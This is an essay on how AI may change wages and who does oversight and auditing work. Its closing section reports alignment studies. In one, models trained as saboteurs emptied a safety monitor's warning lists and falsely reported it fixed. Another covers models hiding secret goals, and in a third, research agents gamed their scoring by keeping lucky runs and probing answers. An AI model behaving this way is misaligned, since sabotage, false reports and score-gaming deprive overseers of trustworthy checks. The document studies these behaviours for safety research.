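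The number of hours has been falling. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch also estimates that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips can support grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*). Each unit of raw computing power therefore supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as it did a year earlier. If auditing improved at the same rate, the 50 hours would become 28 in one year, and at a constant $2 an hour the ceiling would fall from $100 to about $57.

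The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, or 8 billion with cheaper models. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. These estimates count hours of work, and the quality of that work varies.

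Compute is scarce for now. According to Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. This helps keep the ceiling on wages high. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will keep pace with the new hardware or there will be a glut of agents. A glut would benefit the insurer but hurt anyone competing with an agent for work.

A lower wage ceiling in dollars doesn't have to mean a lower standard of living, since $25 buys more if AI makes goods cheaper. Restrepo measures wages by what they can buy. In his model, the value of compute settles above zero because another chip-hour always produces something. The compute needed to replace a person also stops falling, so real wages level off above zero. The model doesn't establish whether that level is enough for a person to live on.

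### Is auditing a bottleneck?

Restrepo doesn't discuss auditing, but he says compute may go to bottleneck work such as reducing existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future, and that judicial work could prove supplementary. Looking for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe is clearly part of reducing existential risks. Hearing an appeal from a customer whose claim an AI agent rejected is closer to judicial work.

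The insurer's weekly audit could be either bottleneck or supplementary work. If the company only wants to know how often its agents make mistakes, a random sample of 1,000 claims gives nearly the same precision whether the agents decide 100,000 claims a year or 100 million. The amount of auditing could then stay fixed as the business grew, like supplementary work. But if the company wants to stop every wrong payment before it goes out, the checking has to grow with the number of claims. Even the fixed sample may be a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition, because the value of catching a systematic error keeps rising as more claims depend on it.

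Most oversight of AI therefore looks more like bottleneck work, and the model implies that compute will eventually do most of it. People could still do some of it, as in the inspection example, but their share would shrink. If oversight turned out to be supplementary, people might keep all of it, but only where their pay was below the cost of the compute that could replace them.

AI might take over alignment research before it takes over much ordinary work. In an extension of the model, Restrepo treats all scientific work as a bottleneck and asks how an economy should divide its compute between science and production. An economy that starts with a backlog of discoveries it could already make should prioritize science at first, because every advance makes all later production more efficient.

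His way of adding up human and AI work suits some jobs better than others. Two people can carry twice as many boxes as one, but ten careless audits that miss the same fraud can't replace a careful one. He also assumes that an extra person always contributes something. Fradkin doubts this for any work that AI can do on a large scale, and asks what a person would do in an automated chip factory. In oversight, a reviewer who keeps a thousand agents waiting for her approval could cost the company more than she saves it, even if she worked for free.

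### Can total wages fall?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI. He considers a small but representative group of workers who leave the AI economy and produce things exactly as they did before. He assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a tenth of the inputs makes a tenth of the output, so the group would be as productive per person as the whole old economy was. It would therefore produce output equal to its old wages. The rest of the economy would lose what the group now contributes, which in a competitive market equals its current wages. Competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available resources, so the move can't increase total output. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

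The argument concerns total wages, so auditors could still lose if other workers gained more. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues consider it unclear whether workers would gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated. They cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

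The biggest weakness is that the zone needs land, energy and materials as well as people. Suppose a farm worker there grows $100 worth of food a day, pays $20 in rent for the land and keeps $80. If data centers and power plants bid the rent up to $70, she keeps $30 for the same work. Korinek and Stiglitz found the same problem with resources in fixed supply. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in this case but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it doesn't, he says, wages and rents together would not fall, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the example they still add up to $100, but a worker who owns no land earns $50 a day less.

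Benzell adds that investors might stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because AI offers a better return. Fradkin calls the idea of people rebuilding the old economy on their own ridiculous. Benzell still sees about a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

Thompson and colleagues also question constant returns, especially on the consumers' side, since people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. They worry that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to change how income is distributed, so that workers no longer earn what they contribute. Restrepo's argument assumes competitive wages, so it doesn't cover that case. The argument gives good reason to think wages could hold up if AI also made land and energy plentiful, but it doesn't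 guarantee that they will.

### A slow decline or a sudden drop

How wages reach their long-run level depends on whether compute or know-how is scarce. Suppose an auditor earns $300 a day, and AI can already do her day's work with 50 chip-hours at $10 each. Replacing her would cost $500, so she keeps her job. As compute becomes more plentiful, its price falls, and at $6 per chip-hour the AI costs the same as she does. After that, her pay falls with the price of compute, without any sudden drop. When compute is the scarce input, AI takes over the tasks that need the least compute first, and workers gradually move to those that need more. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout this transition, although the wages of particular groups fall at times.

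Now suppose chip-hours cost only $2, but nobody knows how to make an AI system audit claims. The auditor can earn $300 because the company has no alternative. As soon as someone discovers a method that takes 50 chip-hours, the most she can earn falls to $100. If AI already does everything else she is trained for, she can't avoid the cut by changing tasks. Meanwhile, pay may jump for workers whose tasks AI still can't do. Restrepo expects inequality to rise sharply in such a transition.

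In both cases, workers protect their pay by moving to tasks that AI doesn't yet do. Restrepo's model fixes the list of tasks from the beginning, so workers have no new tasks to move to. Adding new tasks to the model would help workers only if those tasks went to people rather than AI.

Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the sudden kind of transition, and mentions the high pay of electricians who build data centers. Sevilla's finding that demand for AI exceeds supply suggests that compute is also a constraint. Thompson and colleagues expect a lack of compute to limit automation in some tasks and missing capabilities to limit it in others.

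They also think the whole process could be slow. Annual improvement in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, and they expect AI chips to reach similar physical limits. In an earlier study, Thompson and co-authors estimated that employing people for tasks computer vision could already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch's figures from a year later show no such slowdown so far, though growth in chip sales has fallen since its 2023 peak.

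### When AI systems can run a company together

Restrepo's model has no companies. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, add them and find that employment can depend on how well AI systems work together as well as on how good each one is. They distinguish competence, which raises a firm's output at any size, from coordination, which determines how well productivity holds up as the firm grows. People in large groups lose track of details and work toward different goals, so human firms stop growing at some point. Copies of one AI model could in principle share everything they know and pursue the same goal.

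The paper's example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A firm needs both coding and writing, and its weaker skill holds it back. A coder scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer scores the reverse, so either one working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each reaches 5. A well-chosen team can therefore outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person. The coordinators are poor at both tasks, but they make everyone around them more productive.

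The wages below are expressed as multiples of the cost of running one AI copy. People stop working if they would earn less than 0.25, the value of their alternatives to a job.

| State of AI | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| About as good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

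Of the three roles, the coordinators are closest to the people Noah Smith expects to keep AI agents on track. When AI is superhuman at the tasks but coordinates poorly, the coordinators earn more than the specialists because they raise the output of very capable AI copies. That supports Smith's prediction about who will be in demand, but the coordinators' pay is only a fifth of what it was before AI. If AI then becomes good enough at coordination, they lose their jobs, while the specialists keep working in a small market that the largest AI firms don't take over. Coordination in this model means making a group more productive, which describes managing agents better than auditing them independently.

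Imas and colleagues also show how job losses could be gradual or sudden. They raise the value of people's alternatives to a job from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. In one simulation, people and AI work in the same firm. As AI's task skills rise from 3 to 3.4, the firm gradually lets its specialists go, from about 4.6 to none. In another, people and AI work in separate firms. AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination score rises from 0.80. At about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper, every human firm closes, and specialist employment falls from twelve to zero at once.

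The AI in the second simulation is less competent than the human teams it replaces (4 versus 5), but it wins because its copies work well in larger groups. An insurer with a mixed staff might cut its auditors one at a time, or it might keep them all until a competitor with no employees takes its customers.

The three researchers present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. They say current AI is still fairly poor at coordination. In 2025 tests they cite, groups of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks, often because they lost information when handing over work or didn't check it properly. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent AI breakthroughs to agents working together.

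The result also depends heavily on what people can live on without a job. When their alternatives to work are worth only 0.25, the specialists will accept very low pay, so they stay employed even alongside an AI that is better than everyone at both tasks and at coordination. Imas and colleagues don't extend this case to AI that improves further. In Restrepo's model, people have no alternative to work, so they stay employed however low the ceiling on their pay falls.

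## Why checking AI's work was expected to stay human

Many people who expect human work to last think much of it will consist of checking AI's work. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) sorts forecasts about AI and jobs into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within about a decade. The excited expect it to create more work than it eliminates. The patient expect change to take several decades, with workers moving toward supervising AI and doing tasks that complement it. According to Tawil, even the alarmed think employers will need teams of people for a while to direct AI agents and verify their output.

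The best-known version of the patient view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, rather than something like a separate species. They expect people and organizations to keep control of AI, and they think controlling it will take up a growing share of people's work.

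### From rowing to steering

Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* His main example is software engineering, which he divides into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, then write and debug the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. AI has sped up the middle layer, writing and debugging, but that was only about a third of the work. Even if coding took no time, an engineer who still had to do the other two thirds could finish only one and a half times as much as before.

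He compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He also compares AI research to shipping. People in a rowboat steer as they row, but steering and navigation became specialized jobs once engines moved the ships. He already sees effort in his own field moving from building AI systems to evaluating them.

He expects people to keep this work partly because agents are less dependable than their test scores suggest. An agent that scores 70 percent might succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, and then someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Tawil makes a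 similar point about cost, noting that an AI system that is right 99 percent of the time may still need someone to check all of its work.

Narayanan also argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that evaluation is not one of them because it includes working out what a good system would be like. Whenever AI becomes more capable, somebody also has to evaluate it again for law, journalism and every other field that uses it, and he doesn't think that work scales.

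Some of the evidence for expecting slow change quickly became outdated. In April 2026, Tawil reported that the best AI system could match a professional's work on 4.17 percent of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. By November the best score was 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The higher score weakens the argument that AI can't handle long and complicated work, though it doesn't mean that agents are reliable.

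The argument about verification applies to fewer jobs than it seems to. When the insurer's auditor compares a decided claim with the policy, there is usually a right answer, so this is the kind of work that Narayanan expects AI to get better at. There is no right answer to what the audit should count as an error, such as whether to include a claim that an agent correctly refused on a technicality. But a few people can decide this for every claim the company handles.

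Narayanan's case is partly a recommendation. He opposes automating peer review because researchers would give up control over the direction of their field, and he considers a future of AI-run companies dystopian even if the AI is well-behaved. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI can develop toward augmenting people and that too much research now aims at replacing them. These are reasons to keep people in oversight work, but an employer choosing between a human auditor and an AI system may not share them.

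The forecast depends most on whether a person working with AI will keep doing better than AI alone. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that teams of people and machines were briefly the strongest players of chess and Go, until the machines improved and no longer needed human help. Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, argues, however, that most tasks aren't like chess. He thinks that in many of them, such as long-range weather forecasting, people and machines are already near the limit of what is possible. This would keep AI from being much better than people at those tasks, though it could still be cheaper.

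### The price of a check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic reason to expect a shortage of checking. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first is:

cost to automate = H / [K × (A + P)]

H is a measure of how complex the task is, K is compute, A is public knowledge and P is knowledge that the company keeps to itself. Doubling the compute halves the cost. The second is:

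cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the wage of the expert who checks the work, S is her experience, and t is the delay before anyone can tell whether the work was right. The delay is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a start-up. A longer delay raises the cost because the expert is answerable for the result until it is known, even if her inspection took only an hour. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

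Suppose a check takes two hours for someone with one unit of experience who earns $40 an hour, so it costs $80. A colleague with twice the experience needs only one hour, so she is cheaper at $60 an hour but not at $100. Catalini and colleagues think that, at the top, pay may rise faster with experience than speed does, which would make the best experts the most expensive checkers.

They also expect verification to get more expensive as AI takes over the routine work that gives people experience. That follows if wages stay the same. But if pay rises faster than experience, verification would get cheaper under their formula, because less experienced checkers would cost less per check. Verification would still get more expensive if experts became scarce enough to demand much higher pay. They mention this possibility but leave it out of their wage formula.

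By assumption, compute appears in the first formula but not in the second, so cheaper compute widens the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues also define human verification as only those checks that nobody can yet reduce to a measurement. Once a machine can run a check as a test, they reclassify it as ordinary production. The model therefore can't establish that checking will stay human, just as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model can't establish that new tasks will suit people. Catalini and colleagues extend their model to let AI do the checking at a cost that falls as compute gets cheaper, though it may miss the same errors as the AI it checks.

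### Four kinds of work

A company will automate a task if AI costs less than a worker's wage. It will have the result checked if the check costs less than the most it is willing to pay for it, which Catalini and colleagues call the verification budget. The two conditions divide all work into four zones. Catalini and colleagues named the zones, but the examples below are not theirs.

| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Is checking affordable? | Everyday example |
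|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Adding up a month's receipts, which someone can compare with the bank statement |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Advising a 30-year-old on how to invest for retirement |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking tap, which either drips afterwards or doesn't |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Helping two relatives to end a long quarrel |

As compute becomes more plentiful, work moves out of the two lower rows. A cheap enough repair robot would move tap repair into the safe industrial zone. Work that is hard to check moves into the runaway risk zone instead, where companies use AI and nobody verifies the result.

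### When a company skips the check

It is easy to assume that if checking is difficult and expensive, there will be plenty of work for checkers. But a company can also decide not to check. Suppose the insurer's agents get 2 percent of claims wrong, and each error does $1,500 of harm. The company bears $300 of that, and the rest falls on customers who don't receive what they are owed. The most the company would pay to prevent the errors is:

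0.02 × $300 = $6 per claim

If having a person check a claim costs $15, the company will let the agents decide on their own. The check would prevent $30 of harm on average, so it would be worth paying for if the company bore all of the harm.

Liability can close this gap. If the law makes the insurer compensate its customers in full, each error costs it $1,500, and its verification budget rises from $6 to $30 per claim, enough to justify the $15 check. Catalini and colleagues expect compulsory insurance to have a similar effect, and they think companies will hire expert checkers mainly where failure is expensive for the company itself, as in health care, finance and defense. Where the harm is spread thinly over many people or takes years to appear, the budget may be close to zero. Companies also underspend on checking because it produces tools and precedents that their competitors can use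 for free.

A bigger budget for checks doesn't determine who carries them out. If another AI system could find the same errors for $2 a claim, the insurer would choose it over the $15 auditor with or without full liability, unless the law required a person. The insurer could afford the $2 check even on its original budget of $6. AI would then be doing a check the company would otherwise have skipped, and no auditor would have lost a job to it.

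### How many people checking would employ

Suppose AI agents complete 10 million tasks a day, and a person needs six minutes to check each one. Checking 1 percent, or 100,000 tasks, would take 10,000 hours a day, which is 1,250 people working eight-hour days. Checking every task would take 125,000 people.

If each task had taken a person half an hour before the agents arrived, the same output would have needed 625,000 people. Checking a 1 percent sample would employ one in 500 of them, and checking every task would employ one in five. The number of tasks would have to grow fivefold before checking them all employed as many people as doing them had. In a smaller example from Tawil, four checkout kiosks replace four cashiers, and one employee oversees the kiosks.

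The sample also misses most errors. If the agents get 99 percent of tasks right, they make 100,000 errors a day, and the 1,250 checkers come across about 1,000 of them. That is enough to find common faults, which engineers can correct everywhere, but it does little for a customer whose claim wasn't in the sample. The checkers could find more errors by concentrating on suspicious cases, but another AI system would probably have to pick those cases out of the 10 million.

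Catalini and colleagues consider sampling inevitable because companies can add agents much faster than they can train experts. If the number of tasks grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the capacity to run AI agents, the same 1,250 people would check about 0.2 percent of them after one year and 0.05 percent after two. To keep checking 1 percent, the employer would need 5,750 people after one year and about 26,000 after two. Growth in AI use could create many checking jobs, but only if employers kept the sampling rate constant and kept using people to check.

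### A proof that took a day to check

Some checking needs very little human time, however much work there is to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take almost 24 years.

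The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a program can test whether every step follows from the ones before. Sutherland (2026) checked it at MIT with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and logged the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

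Lean would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement, so people had to make sure that the statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis and not a slightly different conjecture written down by mistake. Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in the library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. Dozens of people also compiled the code themselves, and others contributed checkers in different programming languages in case one had a fault.

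Vetting the statement takes the same effort whether the proof has a hundred lines or 17 million, and nobody would have to vet it again if AI produced a thousand more proofs of it. Lean's checkers are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, so mathematicians didn't have to trust one AI system's opinion of another's work. Two of the checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

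The Lean and Mathlib communities still look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof. This fits the prediction in Narayanan's keynote that science will need new roles for people who extract human understanding from AI's output. That work takes skill, but it is separate from checking, since the communities were fully confident in the proof before anyone had explained it.

Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of easy verification, where checking an answer takes much less effort than understanding how someone found it. Most work has no equivalent of Lean, software that checks formal proofs. The insurer can use a simple program to confirm that no payment exceeds the customer's coverage, but no simple program can tell whether the stain in a photograph came from a burst pipe last week or from years of damp.

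For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. They conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. For example, an idea for a drug eventually needs a trial in patients, and coming up with ideas more easily doesn't shorten the trial.

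The survey supports the view that checking becomes the scarce part of the work. But it relies on scientists' own impressions, and a growing backlog doesn't mean laboratories are hiring people to clear it, since they may be short of equipment, money or patients rather than staff. A scientist can also leave a hypothesis untested until there is time for it, whereas an insurer that can't afford to check a claim still has to decide it.

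### Whether checking would be a good job

If people keep some of the checking, their pay will depend on which parts they keep. Autor (2024) defines expertise as the knowledge or competency that a task requires. Autor and Thompson argue that automation raises pay in an occupation when it removes the tasks that need little expertise, and lowers pay when it removes the ones that need a lot.

Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose jobs looked equally likely to disappear forty years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them with difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so wages rose by 39 percent while employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the complicated parts of their job, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Far more people qualified,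 so wages fell by 13 percent while employment grew by 175 percent. Across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose by about 18 percent when the expertise an occupation required increased by one standard deviation, a measure of how much occupations differ.

A human auditor at the insurance company could end up like either clerk. She reads the file, finds the relevant part of the policy, compares the two and makes a judgment when the answer is unclear. If AI does only the reading and searching, she spends her days on the hardest cases, and the company has to pay well for someone who can decide them. If AI is also better at the hard cases, she may only have to confirm that each file is complete and click a button. Almost anyone could learn that in a week, so the job would pay less. The second outcome is more likely if an AI system audits better than a person from the first day, because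 it will probably be better at the hard cases too.

Her occupation might not even grow, as the inventory clerk's did. The number of inventory clerks rose during a boom in warehousing and delivery, but an insurer that samples 1 percent of its claims doesn't need many people to click a button.

Catalini and colleagues are more optimistic about pay for the best checkers. They expect these workers to gather in a few firms rich enough to guarantee AI's work and cover the losses when it fails. Like the accounting clerk's job, these jobs would pay well but have few openings. Autor and Thompson also think guiding AI systems and interpreting their output could become valuable new kinds of expertise, but they warn that demand for this expertise may not grow fast enough to make up for what other workers lose.

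Anyone who wants one of the well-paid jobs must first become an expert. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a person's experience settles at a level that depends on how much she practices and how quickly her knowledge fades:

experience = (time on routine work + time on simulated practice) / rate of fading

Suppose an auditor spends 60 percent of her time on ordinary claims and her experience fades by 10 percent a year. Her experience settles at 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 units. If AI takes over most ordinary claims and she spends only 20 percent of her time on them, it settles at 2 units, and at the same wage each of her checks costs three times as much. Simulated cases could replace the lost practice, but Catalini and colleagues point out that any task people can simulate perfectly is one they can also automate.

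Autor and Thompson are less worried about this. They expect employers to train beginners wherever experts are valuable enough to justify the cost, much as medical residencies, apprenticeships and flight simulators already give beginners supervised experience before they work alone. For checking AI, whether training is worth the cost depends on how long human experts will stay valuable. A company has little reason to spend five years training an auditor if it expects an AI system to do the job better in two.

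## How well AI performs oversight, auditing and alignment research

The insurer gives its new audit to an AI system because the AI does the job better than a clerk from the first day. "Better" could mean that it catches more of the wrong decisions in the files it reads, reads every file instead of a weekly sample, or works faster and costs less. It might also notice a problem nobody asked it to look for, such as a policy whose wording misleads customers even when the agents apply it correctly. An employer could sensibly choose AI for its coverage and price alone. But if no person is also checking, the AI has to notice these unexpected problems itself.

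By late 2026, researchers had tried AI in most kinds of oversight work, including auditing other models, alignment research, grading and code review. AI was far cheaper than people where anyone compared costs, and it beat them at research problems where the goal was to improve a score. It did much worse at noticing what was missing from a piece of work and at deciding which of many warning signs mattered.

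### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real model, so nobody can tell from a real audit what share of them the auditor missed. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a particular flaw, then asking an auditor to investigate the model without saying what the flaw is. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents that the company tested this way.

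An investigator agent had to uncover the secret goal of a model that had learned to hide it. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which partly show what happens inside a model. It succeeded in 13 percent of attempts and tended to get stuck on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings automatically, the success rate rose to 42 percent. An evaluation agent had a narrower job, writing tests for behaviors that researchers specified. In 88 percent of runs, its test could tell a model with the behavior from one without it. A red-teaming agent, which probes a model in hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it collected.

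Anthropic had earlier given the hidden-goal puzzle to teams of human researchers. But each person can try it only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for reliable statistics, so there is no precise human success rate to compare with the 42 percent. Anthropic also used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other puzzles.

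Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors each, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models), investigated each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text.

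Allowing ten guesses is generous, since in a real audit someone would have to rule out the wrong ones. But Anthropic has much stronger models than Haiku 4.5, so these rates probably understate what an AI auditor can now do. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but the same tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Real flaws arise in neither way, so it is hard to say which result better predicts how the agent would do in a real audit.

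Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but didn't help the auditing agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used them, and sometimes it couldn't tell useful evidence from noise or drew no conclusion from the evidence. One tool meant to make the suspect model more honest lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent.

### Deciding which evidence matters

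Automated audits can test far more situations than people could by hand. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri automates most steps of an audit. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation to test. Petri then simulates the situation, talks to the model over many turns, adjusts when the model does something unexpected, and picks out the most interesting transcripts. For the first release in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 such instructions.

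Updates since then have mainly made the tests more realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make tests harder to recognize, along with 70 new scenarios. In May 2026, Anthropic added an option to test a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

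Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of this kind of audit with and without a person in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 instructions, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then used Petri's results to classify all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

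He did it mainly by reading the transcripts that Petri had scored as most concerning. Petri had judged nearly all individual transcripts correctly, including ones in which a model said it intended to cause harm. But Petri lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report, because all five models often misbehaved in minor ways and an average gives one explicit statement of sabotage almost no weight. A human auditor who finds such a statement knows that it matters more than a thousand small lapses.

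This is good evidence that the audit needed a person in January 2026, but the weakness looks fixable. A program could pass on the worst transcripts instead of averaging them. Treutlein and colleagues also think Petri would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the comparison had been with Anthropic's released models, which misbehaved less. Bowman missed some of the evidence too. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and other experiments show that models can sometimes evade monitors.

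### Research with a score to improve

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in alignment research. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a strong one and looking for ways to keep the weak model's mistakes from limiting the strong model.

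They score a method by the fraction of the gap it closes. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would reach 80 percent if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75 percent after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the method scores 0.75.

The models in the experiment had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

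The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could use the test itself to improve their answers. Some agents cheated. They trained many versions of a model and kept the one that scored best by luck, or changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct answers. On a programming version of the problem, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

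The results carried over only partly to other settings. The best method also worked on math and programming problems, but another successful method worked on math and not on programming. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they could have applied the method better, but they also think the agents' ideas often exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

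The human researchers contributed to the agents' success by giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Agents given these directions improved faster and reached higher scores than agents that chose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A second experiment, published in August, included a broader comparison with humans. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the user wanted). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about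 half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

The agents improved the models on all ten problems. Their best methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one problem from a subset of seven. All had worked in the field for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems.

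The size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends on which methods are compared. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20 percent. That compares the best results of long searches with typical human ideas. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal.

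The researchers also had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem, and because the scores were noisy, the highest was partly luck. On the four problems where a human idea scored above zero, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

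The difference in cost is easier to establish. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200. These figures exclude the cost of the chips used to train the models, but an employer paying for each idea separately would find it hard to justify hiring the researcher.

The methods transferred better than those from April. They worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But they made the trained models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The experiment's safeguard against such damage did not detect these drops because it used only a few hundred test questions, which was enough to detect only larger ones.

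In a further trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score in Petri's audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. The comparison covers only the ten problems in the study, but it shows that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one.

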